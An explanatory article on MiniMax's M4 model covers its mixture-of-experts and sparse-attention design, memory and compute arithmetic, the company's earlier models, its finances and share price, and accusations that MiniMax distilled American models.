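# MiniMax M4: the 2.74-trillion-parameter multimodal model released in December 2026

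## What was released, and the terms needed to follow it

MiniMax M4 is a large language model, a program that produces text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It accepts text, images and video. MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose shares trade in Hong Kong, announced it on 3 December 2026. The company said M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which it uses 66 billion for each token, and a context window (the amount of material it can work with at once) of one million tokens. MiniMax called M4 "the most intelligent model we have ever trained" and placed it at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models on most of the tasks it had observed, including coding, chip design, finance and computer use. That comparison excludes the best American models. According to *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026), a report from the business news site Caixin (财新网), M4 ranks first among Chinese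 open models on 27 of the 30 benchmarks MiniMax listed but still trails the top foreign closed models.

Customers can reach M4 in three ways, all running on MiniMax's own service. The API lets programmers send requests from their own software, M Plan is a subscription, and MiniMax Code is a coding agent, in which the model edits files and runs commands until it finishes a job. MiniMax has not yet released the weights, the file of numbers that others would need to run M4 themselves. Its public repository holds a technical report and a notice that the weights will follow, with no licence or date, according to PyTorchKR's *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), a Korean developer forum's summary of that report. The company wants to finish internal and outside safety evaluations first and hopes to do so within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic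 chip support* (2026).

### Tokens, parameters and experts

A language model processes text, images and video in pieces called tokens. A short common word is often one token, while a long one such as "heterogeneous" may take several. *MiniMax-M4*, a page on the model by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, equates a million tokens to about 1,500 A4 pages.

A parameter, also called a weight, is a number that training adjusts. If a taxi fare is a fixed charge plus a rate per kilometre, the fare formula has two parameters, and someone could work out both from old receipts. Training a language model also works out parameters from data, but there are vastly more of them. The training program repeatedly adjusts them slightly so that the model predicts the next token better.

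In the simplest kind of network, every token passes through every parameter, so a larger model needs proportionally more computation. A mixture of experts (MoE) reduces the computation by using only some of its parameters for each token. Most of M4's layers, the stages through which a token passes in turn, contain 384 separate sub-networks, or experts. A small router scores the experts for each text token and sends the token to four of them, and one further expert processes every token. MiniMax's older M2 sends each token to eight of 256 experts and so uses only 9.8 billion of its 229.9 billion parameters at a time, according to Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert a subject, and the division of labour emerges in training.

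An MoE reduces computation but not storage. The model may use any of its experts for the next token, so all of them must stay available. At one byte per parameter, M4's 2.74 trillion parameters would take up 2.74 terabytes.

M4 is also "natively multimodal". When MiniMax described its previous flagship, M3, this way, it meant that training mixed text with other kinds of input from the first step, rather than attaching a vision component to a text model after training it.

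### Attention, the KV cache and memory

Take the sentence "The parcel did not fit through the letterbox because it was too wide." To process "it", a model has to draw on "parcel" more than on "letterbox". Attention is the step that does this. For each token the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of each earlier token (and with its own), turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and then sums the values in those proportions:

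output for token i = Σ w(i,j) · v(j), where w(i,j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d)

In this formula, q, k and v are the query, key and value, d is the length of a query, and both sums run over the tokens up to i. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the first contributes most of the result.

The number of comparisons in full attention grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 comparisons, and a text of a million tokens needs about 500 billion. To reduce this work, M4 uses sparse attention, which runs the full calculation only on selected blocks of earlier tokens.

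The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again for each new token. Without the cache, producing the 1,001st token would mean reprocessing the first thousand. The cache saves this computation but takes up memory. For each token, each of M4's 68 layers stores one list of 256 numbers that serves as both key and value. At one byte per number, that is about 17 kilobytes per token and about 17.4 gigabytes for a full context of a million tokens, not counting the index that the model uses to select blocks.

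Long jobs fill such a cache because every tool call produces more text for the model to process. In one of MiniMax's launch demonstrations, M4 started from an empty folder, worked for 24 hours and built a desktop web browser of about 120,000 lines of code. It made more than 4,000 tool calls, according to 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix.

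The cache would ideally be kept in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the AI chip and supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. But HBM is scarce, and the model's parameters also take up space in it. If a chip had 70 gigabytes of HBM left after loading the parameters, four users with full million-token contexts would fill it, and a fifth would have to wait even if the chip had computing power to spare. Ordinary solid-state drives offer far more storage for the money but are much slower. MiniMax's MFlashKV system keeps most of the cache on these drives, and a good part of M4's engineering goes into hiding the delay.

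Running a trained model is called inference, and it has two phases, prefill and decode. Suppose a user pastes in a 300-page contract, about 200,000 tokens, and asks for a ten-line summary. During prefill, the model processes the contract. All of its tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process many of them in parallel, and computing power tends to limit the speed. During decode, the model generates the summary. Each new token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the active parameters and the relevant part of the cache again at every step, and memory speed tends to matter more. Tokens per second (TPS) can measure either the speed one user gets or a chip's total output, called throughput. A chip that serves ten people at 100 TPS each has a throughput of 1,000 TPS.

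### Reinforcement learning and open weights

Pre-training, the first and longest stage, teaches a model to predict the next token across a very large body of material. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. For example, the model might receive a program with a bug and a sandbox, which is a sealed-off computer environment where it can do no damage. It tries a repair, and the sandbox runs the program's tests. Training then makes the steps that led to the repair more likely in future if the tests pass, and less likely if they fail. This requires a reliable way to check a repair, but nobody has to write the correct one. RL uses a lot of inference because the model has to produce each attempt in full, token by token.

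Open weights are parameters that a developer publishes for download, as MiniMax did with M3. The M3 page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists a Dell server with Nvidia chips that can run it, so a company with that server can use the model without sending its data to MiniMax. Licences vary, and some restrict commercial use. Open source in the strict sense also includes what others need to rebuild the model, though MiniMax and the Chinese press use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably.

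Artificial Analysis currently lists M4 as proprietary, so statements that M4 ranks first among open models depend on a publication that has not happened yet.

### "The intelligence frontier under compute constraints"

This phrase is the subtitle of MiniMax's announcement. "Compute" is the processing capacity a developer has for training and running models. The "frontier" is the best performance anyone has reached, which MiniMax's own claim limits to anyone in China or anyone with an open model. MiniMax's reasoning is that larger models can solve harder problems, but it cannot get as much compute as it wants to train them, so it has to get more out of what it has. It names HBM capacity as a primary constraint and points to the relatively limited supply within China.

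M4 is still a large model, with more than six times as many parameters as M3, which has about 428 billion. MiniMax instead reduces the memory and time that each token takes. At a company event on 6 December, founder Yan Junjie described extreme efficiency as the precondition for pushing the frontier at all, not merely a way to save money, 凤凰网科技 reported. The argument is strongest for RL, where attempts that take less memory and time allow more attempts on the same chips. Yan also said M4 was probably the best model in China at present, and gave it a mark of 50 by the company's internal standard.

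MiniMax lists three design principles.

1. The model should run efficiently on different families of chips. MiniMax can then add together whatever hardware it manages to obtain, including Huawei's Ascend 950DT and the Zhenwu M890 SuperNode from T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. A design that ran well only on Nvidia's chips would waste much of that supply.

2. Each chip should work as close to its limit as possible, which MiniMax pursues by designing the model and its software around the hardware. As a sign of success the company reports that it hit the "power wall" on several chip platforms during most stages of development, meaning that the chips drew as much electricity as they could. This suggests busy chips. It is weaker evidence than a count of useful calculations per second would be, because wasted work draws power too.

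3. Inference efficiency should count for as much as training efficiency, because RL and evaluation take 30–40% of all the compute that MiniMax spends on research and development.

The third principle is the least obvious, since a developer that thought of inference only as a way to serve customers would miss it. If RL and evaluation took 35% of the budget and consisted entirely of inference, doubling the speed of inference would free 17.5% of the whole budget for other work. The real gain would be smaller, because RL also uses compute to adjust the parameters, but it would still be large for a company that is short of chips.

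MiniMax also reports that M4's RL used the equivalent of 20% of its pre-training compute. This does not conflict with the 30–40% figure, which is a share of the company's whole research effort and includes evaluation.

### Who has produced the evidence so far

Most of what anyone knows about M4 comes from MiniMax, and outsiders have had the model for only a few days. The evidence falls into these kinds:

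- MiniMax published the specification and the description of the design, in its announcement and technical report. PyTorchKR points out that nobody outside can reproduce the figures on architecture and serving efficiency until the weights are available.

- The training experiments and the speed tests of M4's attention mechanism are MiniMax's own as well. Outsiders can read about the methods but cannot yet repeat the measurements on M4.

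- For the chip comparison, MiniMax measured M4 on Huawei's 950DT and took its figures for other models on Nvidia's GB300 from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. The comparison therefore changes the model, the chip and the tester all at once.

- Benchmark scores come from several hands. MiniMax compiled the table of 30, which includes some results that third parties obtained through the API and two finance tests that another MiniMax model graded. Artificial Analysis ran its own set of nine evaluations. Arena, a site best known for ranking models by people's votes, also lists M4.

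- Reviewers have tried M4 on tasks of their own choosing. The technology site ifanr had early access and published 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) on launch night. 有机大橘子 (2026), in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, wrote up two days of use on 6 December. Such trials can turn up faults that a benchmark passes over, such as the crudely modelled human faces that 爱范儿 found in M4's 3D scenes, but they cover few tasks and rest largely on the reviewer's eye.

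- The security findings are MiniMax's own, among them that M4 can break some published cryptographic schemes, as Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported for the Global Times on 8 December.

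## MiniMax's earlier models, from MiniMax-01 to M3.1 Flash

M4 continues a line of language models that MiniMax started in January 2025 with MiniMax-01. In less than two years the company halved the size of its models, enlarged them again, and changed the attention mechanism twice. The table lists the main releases, with M4 for comparison.

| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Context window (tokens) | Attention |
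|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 1 million in training, up to 4 million in use | Lightning (linear), with full attention in every eighth layer |
| M1 | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 1 million | Same as MiniMax-01 |
| M2 | October 2025 | 229.9 billion | 9.8 billion | 192,000 | Full |
| M2.5 | Between M2 and M2.7 | Same as M2 | Same as M2 | 192,000 | Full |
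| M2.7 | March 2026 | Same as M2 | About 10 billion | 192,000 | Full |
| M3 | June 2026 | About 428 billion | About 23 billion | 1 million | Sparse (MSA) |
| M3.1 Flash | October 2026 | About 428 billion | 23 billion | 1 million | Sparse |
| M4 | December 2026 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 1 million | Sparse (MSA2) |

MiniMax-01 uses about 10% of its parameters for each token, while M2 uses 4.3%, M3 5.4% and M4 2.4%. M4 has six times as many total parameters as MiniMax-01 but only 1.4 times as many active ones.

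MiniMax had some evidence that a model does better with more, smaller experts. MiniMax-01 sends each token to two of 32 large experts, while M2 sends each token to eight of 256 smaller ones. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical report on M2, M2.5 and M2.7, compares two small test models that each had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active, and received the same amount of training. One picked two of 32 experts for each token, and the other picked eight of 128. The model with 128 experts scored 24.1 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 19.6 for the other, and 32.5 on the programming test HumanEval, compared with 29.7. Its scores on three other tests were higher by less than a point. M4 has more experts than M2 but picks fewer of them for each token, a combination this comparison did not cover.

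### Lightning attention in MiniMax-01 and M1

MiniMax designed MiniMax-01 for long texts. According to its technical report, *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company chose the model's size so that one machine with eight chips and 640 gigabytes of memory could process more than a million tokens. At one byte per parameter, the parameters take up 456 gigabytes and leave 184 gigabytes for everything else.

Full attention is expensive at that length because of the exponential in its formula. The value of exp(q·k) depends on the query and the key together, so for each new query the model has to go back to every earlier key. Linear attention leaves the exponential out, which allows a different order of calculation:

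output for token i = Σ (q(i)·k(j)) v(j) = q(i)ᵀ S(i), where S(i) = S(i−1) + k(i) v(i)ᵀ

S is a running total in the form of a square grid of numbers. For each token, the model multiplies every number in the key by every number in the value and adds the products to the grid. To produce an output it multiplies the query by the grid and never returns to the earlier tokens. (The real mechanism also rescales the result.)

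Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each. One token has the key (1, 0) and the value (5, 7), and another has the key (0, 1) and the value (2, 3). The grid then has the rows (5, 7) and (2, 3), and the query (1, 0) retrieves exactly (5, 7). Adding a third token with the key (1, 1) and the value (4, 4) changes the rows to (9, 11) and (6, 7). The same query now retrieves (9, 11), the sum of the first and third tokens' values, because a grid of fixed size can keep only a limited number of tokens separate.

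In MiniMax-01 each key has 128 numbers, so a grid holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. At the millionth token, updating and reading the grid takes about 7,800 times fewer multiplications than full attention.

The running total slows training. The whole text is available then, so a chip could process many tokens at once, but each grid depends on the one before, so the chip has to go through the text token by token. Lightning attention, which members of MiniMax's team had developed earlier, divides the text into blocks. Inside a block it compares queries and keys directly, in parallel. For everything before the block it uses the grid, which it updates once per block. The total work still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

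MiniMax kept full attention in every eighth layer, or ten of the 80, and only those ten need a KV cache that grows with the text. Based on the dimensions in the report, the cache for a million tokens takes up about 20 gigabytes at one byte per number. With full attention in all 80 layers, it would take up about 164 gigabytes, nearly filling the space left on that machine.

To make M1, released in June 2025, MiniMax trained MiniMax-01 on a further 7.5 trillion tokens and then used reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. The model's attempts were very long, so it helped that its attention required little computation. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) puts the computation for an output of 100,000 tokens at about a quarter of what R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, would need. The full reinforcement learning run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips,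 at a rental cost of $534,700. The software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them differed in numerical precision, and M1's rewards did not rise until MiniMax corrected the mismatch.

### The return to full attention in M2

M2 uses full attention in all 62 of its layers, and its context window is less than a fifth of M1's. Users asked why MiniMax had gone backwards. Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, wrote *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* in reply, and MiniMax (2025) posted a version on Hugging Face on 30 October.

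The main reason was quality. During the development of MiniMax-01, the lightning hybrid had matched full attention on the usual benchmarks. At a larger scale it proved weaker at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to connect facts from separate places, such as the owner of a company from one document and that owner's address from another. MiniMax devised substitute tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or whether other weaknesses remained. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, and the only reason to use a more efficient form of attention was to save computation.

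The supporting software was also less mature. Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, so its running totals are harder to store in compact, memory-saving number formats. Operators of AI services also rely on prefix caching, which reuses stored computation when requests begin with the same text. Raschka notes that this is especially valuable for coding agents, because many attempts start from the same files and tool history. MiniMax had also yet to work out how to combine linear attention with speculative decoding, in which a small module predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in one pass. Sun thought all these problems could be solved. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention once the text reaches a few thousand tokens, but MiniMax could not yet get that saving in practice.

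MiniMax also tried a different hybrid for M2, with sliding-window attention, in which a token draws only on a fixed number of the most recent tokens. The company converted part of the attention to this form in models that had begun with full attention, then continued pre-training. The first five rows below are scores after pre-training, and the last three are from after further training on example answers.

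| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the commonest words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding the commonest words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into English, from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Translation out of English, from material in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
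| Customer service, telecoms (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

The hybrid matched full attention on short texts but did clearly worse on long ones. It scored higher on some of the agent tests, so Raschka reads the result as mixed rather than clearly favoring full attention. Sun explains that a model learns how to retrieve information across a long text early in pre-training, and that later training hardly changes this. The experiment is therefore good evidence against converting a finished model, but weaker evidence against training one from the start with a mechanism that needs less compute.

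M2.5 and M2.7 kept this architecture, and MiniMax improved them mainly through further training. They also have three modules for predicting upcoming tokens, while M2 has one. MiniMax used M2.7 in its own research to read logs, debug training runs and adjust settings, and estimates that this system handles 30–50% of its daily work on RL experiments. Raschka points out that this is an internal estimate without enough detail for others to check.

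### Sparse attention in M3 and M3.1 Flash

In May 2026, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* still maintained that no efficient attention variant reliably matched full attention in real use. It also said that efficient attention would matter more as texts grew longer and chips improved more slowly. MiniMax released M3, which used sparse attention, on 1 June. The company said it chose sparse attention because full attention needs too much computation at the lengths that long agent tasks reach.

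MiniMax's sparse attention (MSA) differs from both mechanisms that had disappointed the company. Lightning attention blends all earlier tokens into one grid of numbers, and a sliding window cuts off everything beyond a fixed distance. MSA keeps the key and value of every earlier token and selects the blocks that look relevant to each query. The model can therefore retrieve a detail intact from half a million tokens back, but it may miss the detail if it doesn't select the right block.

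MiniMax reports that M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at a context of one million tokens. M2's window ended at 192,000 tokens, so it could not handle a context that long, and the saving is smaller on shorter texts. MiniMax also says that MSA matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its trials. There is reason for caution because MiniMax-01's hybrid attention also matched full attention on the benchmarks of the day, and its weakness appeared only at a larger scale. M4 has nearly three times M3's active parameters and a revised attention mechanism, so M3's trials cannot establish that M4 reasons well across long texts.

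MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on 19 October. It is the same size as M3 but cheaper to run. MiniMax attributes the model's speed, typically more than 170 tokens per second for each user, to "more aggressive sparsity", and says agent tasks cost 70% less than on its predecessor. Before the launch, an early version processed more than 200 trillion tokens under the name Space Bunny, and users did not know who had made it. TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) also mentions support for several makes of chip, which became a central aim of M4.

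MiniMax published the weights of M3 two weeks after launch and those of M3.1 Flash after four days. This record makes its promise to release M4's weights more credible, though M4 is far more capable and MiniMax has tied the release of the weights to safety evaluations.

### The plan for M3 Pro

On 8 July 2026 the American technology publication The Information reported that MiniMax was planning a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. IT之家's *消息称稀宇科技MiniMax计划推出参数规模2.7万亿新一代大模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, gives the model's internal code name as M3 Pro and says MiniMax expected to release it, with open weights, in the third quarter at the earliest. The story relied on unnamed sources, but MiniMax confirmed its outline on 26 August. On a call about its half-year results, the company said M3 Pro would grow to about 3 trillion parameters, with more reinforcement learning and more training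 on long tasks, according to 第一财经's *MiniMax：未来MiniMax M3Pro的参数规模预计提升至约3T* (2026). When MiniMax announced M3.1 Flash in October, it was still promising a "Pro" model for later.

M4 is probably that model under a new name. Its 2.74 trillion parameters round to the 2.7 trillion in the July story, and its training has the emphasis that MiniMax described in August. MiniMax was also short of chips, so it is unlikely to have trained two models of this size within a few months. This evidence doesn't confirm that they are the same model, however, and the matching size doesn't show how much the design changed between July and December. MSA2, for example, may have been planned from the start or added later.

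### The M3 setback

钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology and business site, describes the commercial trouble M3 ran into in its first week. Along with the model, MiniMax introduced new billing for its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. It switched from packages with a set allowance of calls to charging by the token, and closed some of the cheaper packages to new customers. Users complained that they no longer knew what their work would cost. On 5 June the company apologised for not explaining the change beforehand and for its treatment of existing subscribers, and announced compensation. It had also set M3's API price at about twice that of M2.7, and a week after the launch it cut the price by about half.

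JPMorgan then lowered its rating of the shares from "overweight" to "neutral" and its target price from HK$1,100 to HK$400. Citi cut its target in July, citing doubts about M3's reception and whether users would stay.

Competition added to MiniMax's problems. 虎嗅网's August article *在座各位，谁还站MiniMax？* (2026) points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu overtook M3 with GLM-5.2 within 12 days. It also criticises M3 for being much smaller than GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

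MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January at HK$165 a share. The price reached HK$1,330 on 18 March, after the release of M2.7. It fell 15.7% on the day M3 came out and touched HK$86.80 on 25 November, 93.5% below the peak. M3 explains only part of the decline. In July a ban on selling about 48.9% of the company's shares expired, and investors were lowering their valuations of AI companies in general.

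MiniMax's business was growing fast and losing money. In the first half of 2026, according to 钛媒体, revenue rose 283% to $116.6 million, more than in the whole of 2025. The API and other services for developers and businesses brought in 63.4% of it, and consumer apps brought in the rest. Research and development cost $297 million, about two and a half times the revenue. The adjusted net loss, which leaves out share-based pay and some accounting items, more than doubled to $293 million. At the end of June, MiniMax had $1.32 billion in cash, enough to cover a little over two years of losses at that rate.

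Reports disagree about whether the company's gross margin rose or fell. 虎嗅网 reports that it fell from 33.5% to 17.8%, while 钛媒体 reports that it rose from 12.1% to 17.9%. 钛媒体 also reports that gross profit grew by 464.8%. Combined with the growth in revenue, that implies a margin of about 12% a year earlier, which fits 钛媒体's figures but not 虎嗅网's.

MiniMax told investors that its annual recurring revenue had passed $800 million in August. 虎嗅网 explains that the company calculated this by multiplying one week's revenue by 52, whereas the usual method multiplies a monthly average by 12. One unusually busy week can therefore inflate the figure.

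### Yan's reorganisation and the share price at launch

At MiniMax's partner event on 6 December, Yan Junjie said the company had done "very badly" with M3. He blamed the way the company was organised. MiniMax also makes video, speech and music models and consumer apps, and only one department was working on language models at the time. Yan concluded that a company whose business is large models should put the whole company to work on them.

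Over the following five months, MiniMax reorganised its teams, technology and infrastructure around one goal, a more intelligent model, according to 东方财富网's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026). 凤凰网科技 reports that the company rebuilt about 80% of its infrastructure over the past year.

The founder gave this explanation three days after a successful launch. It may well be right, but M4 also differs from M3 in size, attention and training, and nobody can separate the effect of the reorganisation from the effects of those changes. The Information's story about M3 Pro appeared just as the five months began, so MiniMax was already planning a much larger model by then. Yan's score of 50 for M4 is also a judgement. It shows investors and staff that he regards the model as unfinished, but it can't be compared with a benchmark score or with another company's opinion of its own model.

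The share price recovered part of its losses around the launch. It rose 19.14% on 3 December, before MiniMax announced M4 that evening. Investors may have been buying in expectation of the model. On 4 December, the first trading day after the announcement, the shares reached HK$195.80, 48% above the previous close, and finished at HK$155.40, up 17.19%. They gained 39.6% over the two days, but still closed below the January listing price and 88% below the March peak.

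### Allegations of distillation

American companies and agencies have accused MiniMax of training its models on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller versions, but the accusers say Chinese companies used false accounts to distill other companies' models, in violation of the terms of service.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* on 23 February 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as sources of such attacks. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax and says these concentrated on agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within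 24 hours.

Anthropic expresses high confidence in the attribution, which it bases on request metadata, network infrastructure, and a match between the timing and MiniMax's public product plans. Its post gives totals and conclusions without the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. The post says that resellers of access mix such traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes attribution harder. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, placed it in a long dispute over the limits of normal industry practice.

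In September a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distillation, and said the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. In their summary, they are specific about DeepSeek, mentioning its R1 and V3 models, and about Alibaba's Qwen family, but they say only that MiniMax also took part. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Neither Anthropic's post nor the agencies' summary includes a reply from MiniMax.

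The February accusation must concern a model from the M2 generation or earlier. Anthropic says it followed the campaign from data collection to the launch of the resulting model, so that model was out by 23 February 2026, before M3 appeared in June and M4 in December. If the accusation is true, M4 might still have benefited indirectly, through data or methods that MiniMax carried over from older models. Neither accusation contains evidence that it did, or that MiniMax trained M4 on Claude's outputs.

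## The specification: parameters, experts and input types

M4 and M3 both send each text token to four chosen experts and one shared expert, but M4 chooses from 384 experts and M3 from 128. M3's published configuration shows in detail how this kind of expert layer works.

### The path of one token

The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which each layer revises. The length of the list is called the hidden size, and M3's is 6,144, according to MiniMax's configuration file on Hugging Face. A layer first applies attention, then passes the revised list, x, to the experts in four steps.

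1. The router scores every expert. It holds a list of 6,144 numbers, r(e), for each expert e, and computes s(e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(e)·x)). Each score lies between 0 and 1. Unlike the weights in attention, the scores do not have to add up to one, so several experts can score highly for the same token.

2. The router picks the four experts with the highest s(e) + b(e). The second term, b(e), is a correction that steers tokens away from overused experts.

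3. Each of the four experts processes x. An expert is a small network made of three grids of parameters. Two of the grids each turn the 6,144 numbers into 3,072, the expert combines the two results, and the third grid turns the outcome back into 6,144 numbers. One expert therefore has 3 × 6,144 × 3,072 parameters, or about 56.6 million.

4. The layer adds up the results. In the usual form of this method, each expert's output F(e) counts in proportion to its score, and the shared expert's output comes on top:

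y = F(shared) + Σ g(e) · F(e), where g(e) = s(e) / Σ s(m)

Both sums run over the four chosen experts. If their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2, their outputs get weights of 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The correction b(e) affects which experts the router picks but not their weights.

The layer adds y to x and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the next token. M3's vocabulary has 200,064 tokens.

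Each of M3's first three layers has one ordinary network instead of experts. The other 57 layers have 129 experts each, including the shared one, and these experts hold about 416 billion of M3's 427 billion parameters. MiniMax had already used the same kind of scoring and correction in M2.5 and M2.7, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7 inference benchmarks*.

For M4, the published figures allow an estimate of how the parameters divide between experts and everything else. Let E be the billions of parameters in experts and D the billions in parts that every token uses, such as attention. If the shared expert is as large as the others, a token uses 5 of every 385 expert parameters:

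E + D = 2,740 and (5/385) · E + D = 66

The solution is E ≈ 2,709 and D ≈ 31, so each token uses about 35 billion parameters in experts and 31 billion elsewhere. The same method gives 421 billion expert parameters for M3, close to the 416 billion in its configuration. If all but a few of M4's 68 layers have experts, each expert has roughly 105 million parameters, nearly twice as many as an M3 expert.

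By the same estimate, M4 uses only 1.3% of its expert parameters for each token, compared with 3.9% in M3. The headline figure of 2.4% is the share of all its parameters that M4 uses for each token.

Until MiniMax releases M4's weights, outsiders cannot count its parameters or measure how evenly its router spreads tokens across experts. They can do both for M3, and SemiAnalysis cites file data that put that model at exactly 427,040,140,160 parameters. MiniMax has given only rounded totals for M4.

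### Memory and computation

Every expert has to stay available, so the total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs. At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, M4's 2.74 trillion parameters take up 1.37 terabytes.

Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also store scaling factors and usually keep some parts of the model in a more precise format. Hugging Face's *MiniMax M3 AWQ INT4*, a 4-bit copy of M3, takes up 240 gigabytes, about 12% more than the 214 gigabytes given by the same arithmetic. With the same increase, M4 would need about 1.54 terabytes.

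The number of active parameters determines most of the computation. The model performs about one multiplication and one addition per token for each active parameter, so a forward pass (one trip through all the layers) takes about 2 × 66 billion = 132 billion operations per token. The comparisons in attention add further operations, which increase with the length of the text.

| Model | Experts picked per token | Active share | Weights at 4 bits | Operations per token |
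|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | 2 of 32 | 10.1% | 228 GB | 92 billion |
| M2 | 8 of 256 | 4.3% | 115 GB | 20 billion |
| M3 | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared | 5.4% | 214 GB | 46 billion |
| M4 | 4 of 384, plus 1 shared | 2.4% | 1,370 GB | 132 billion |

M4 needs 6.4 times as much memory for its weights as M3, but only 2.9 times as much computation per token. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need about 5.5 trillion operations per token instead of 132 billion, or 42 times as many. Leaving attention aside, a group of chips that together sustain 5 quadrillion operations per second would process a 200,000-token contract in about 5 seconds with M4, and in more than three and a half minutes if M4 used all its parameters.

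Decode speed depends on how many parameters the chips have to read from memory. When the model serves many users at once, that number is between the 66 billion needed for a single token and the full 2.74 trillion, because different users' tokens mostly need different experts. If the router picked experts evenly and at random, 100 tokens would activate about 250 of the 384 experts in each layer, so the chips would read nearly two-thirds of all the expert weights.

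### The case for a very sparse model, and its costs

Sparsity lets a company that is short of chips enlarge a model without a proportional increase in computation per token. A model without experts that used as much computation per token as M4 would have only 66 billion parameters in which to store what it learned. Sparsity saves computation on every token the model processes, whether in pre-training, reinforcement learning or service to customers.

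MiniMax's published experiment on experts gives this argument limited support. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that many small experts did better than a few large ones. Both test models used 2 billion of their 17.8 billion parameters (11%), so the experiment shows a benefit from dividing the same parameters more finely, but does not test whether a model gains from using a smaller share of its parameters, which is the change MiniMax made between M3 and M4.

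M4's router can form about 892 million different groups of four experts in a layer, compared with about 10.7 million in M3. M2, which picked eight of 256 experts, could form about 410 trillion, so variety of combinations was probably not MiniMax's main aim. Picking four experts instead of eight has a practical advantage, because the system sends each token to fewer places.

Sparsity also makes the model harder to run, partly because experts can receive uneven loads. An expert that receives more tokens early in training learns more, scores higher and receives more still, while others learn little. Even a moderate imbalance wastes time. Suppose an operator spreads 384 experts evenly over 48 chips and processes 4,800 tokens together. Each token goes to four experts, so a chip should receive 400 on average. If one chip receives 800, the other 47 finish early and wait, and the layer takes about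 twice as long.

The correction b(e) moves tokens away from overloaded experts. Suppose two experts have scores of 0.20 and 0.19 for the fourth place, and the first is overloaded. Training lowers the first expert's correction by 0.02, so the token goes to the second. The drawback is that the router sometimes selects an expert it scored lower.

M4 is also inefficient with small batches. A chip has to read an expert's parameters from memory whether one token needs them or a hundred do, so an operator wants many tokens to share each read. On average, each expert receives one of every 32 tokens in a batch in M3, and one of every 96 in M4. Giving each expert 64 tokens therefore takes a batch of 2,048 tokens in M3 and 6,144 in M4. During decode, that means serving thousands of requests at once, each with its own KV cache. MiniMax's choice of experts is therefore part of the reason it worked on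 shrinking the cache.

When a token's experts are on other chips, the system also has to send the token's list of numbers to those chips and bring the results back. In M3, the list has 6,144 numbers at two bytes each, or about 12 kilobytes. Sending it to four experts and back, in 57 layers, moves about 5.6 megabytes per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, a chip would have to exchange 5.6 gigabytes every second. The delays also add up, because each layer has to wait for its results before the next can start. M4 has more layers than M3, so it needs more of these exchanges unless the operator can place a token's experts close together.

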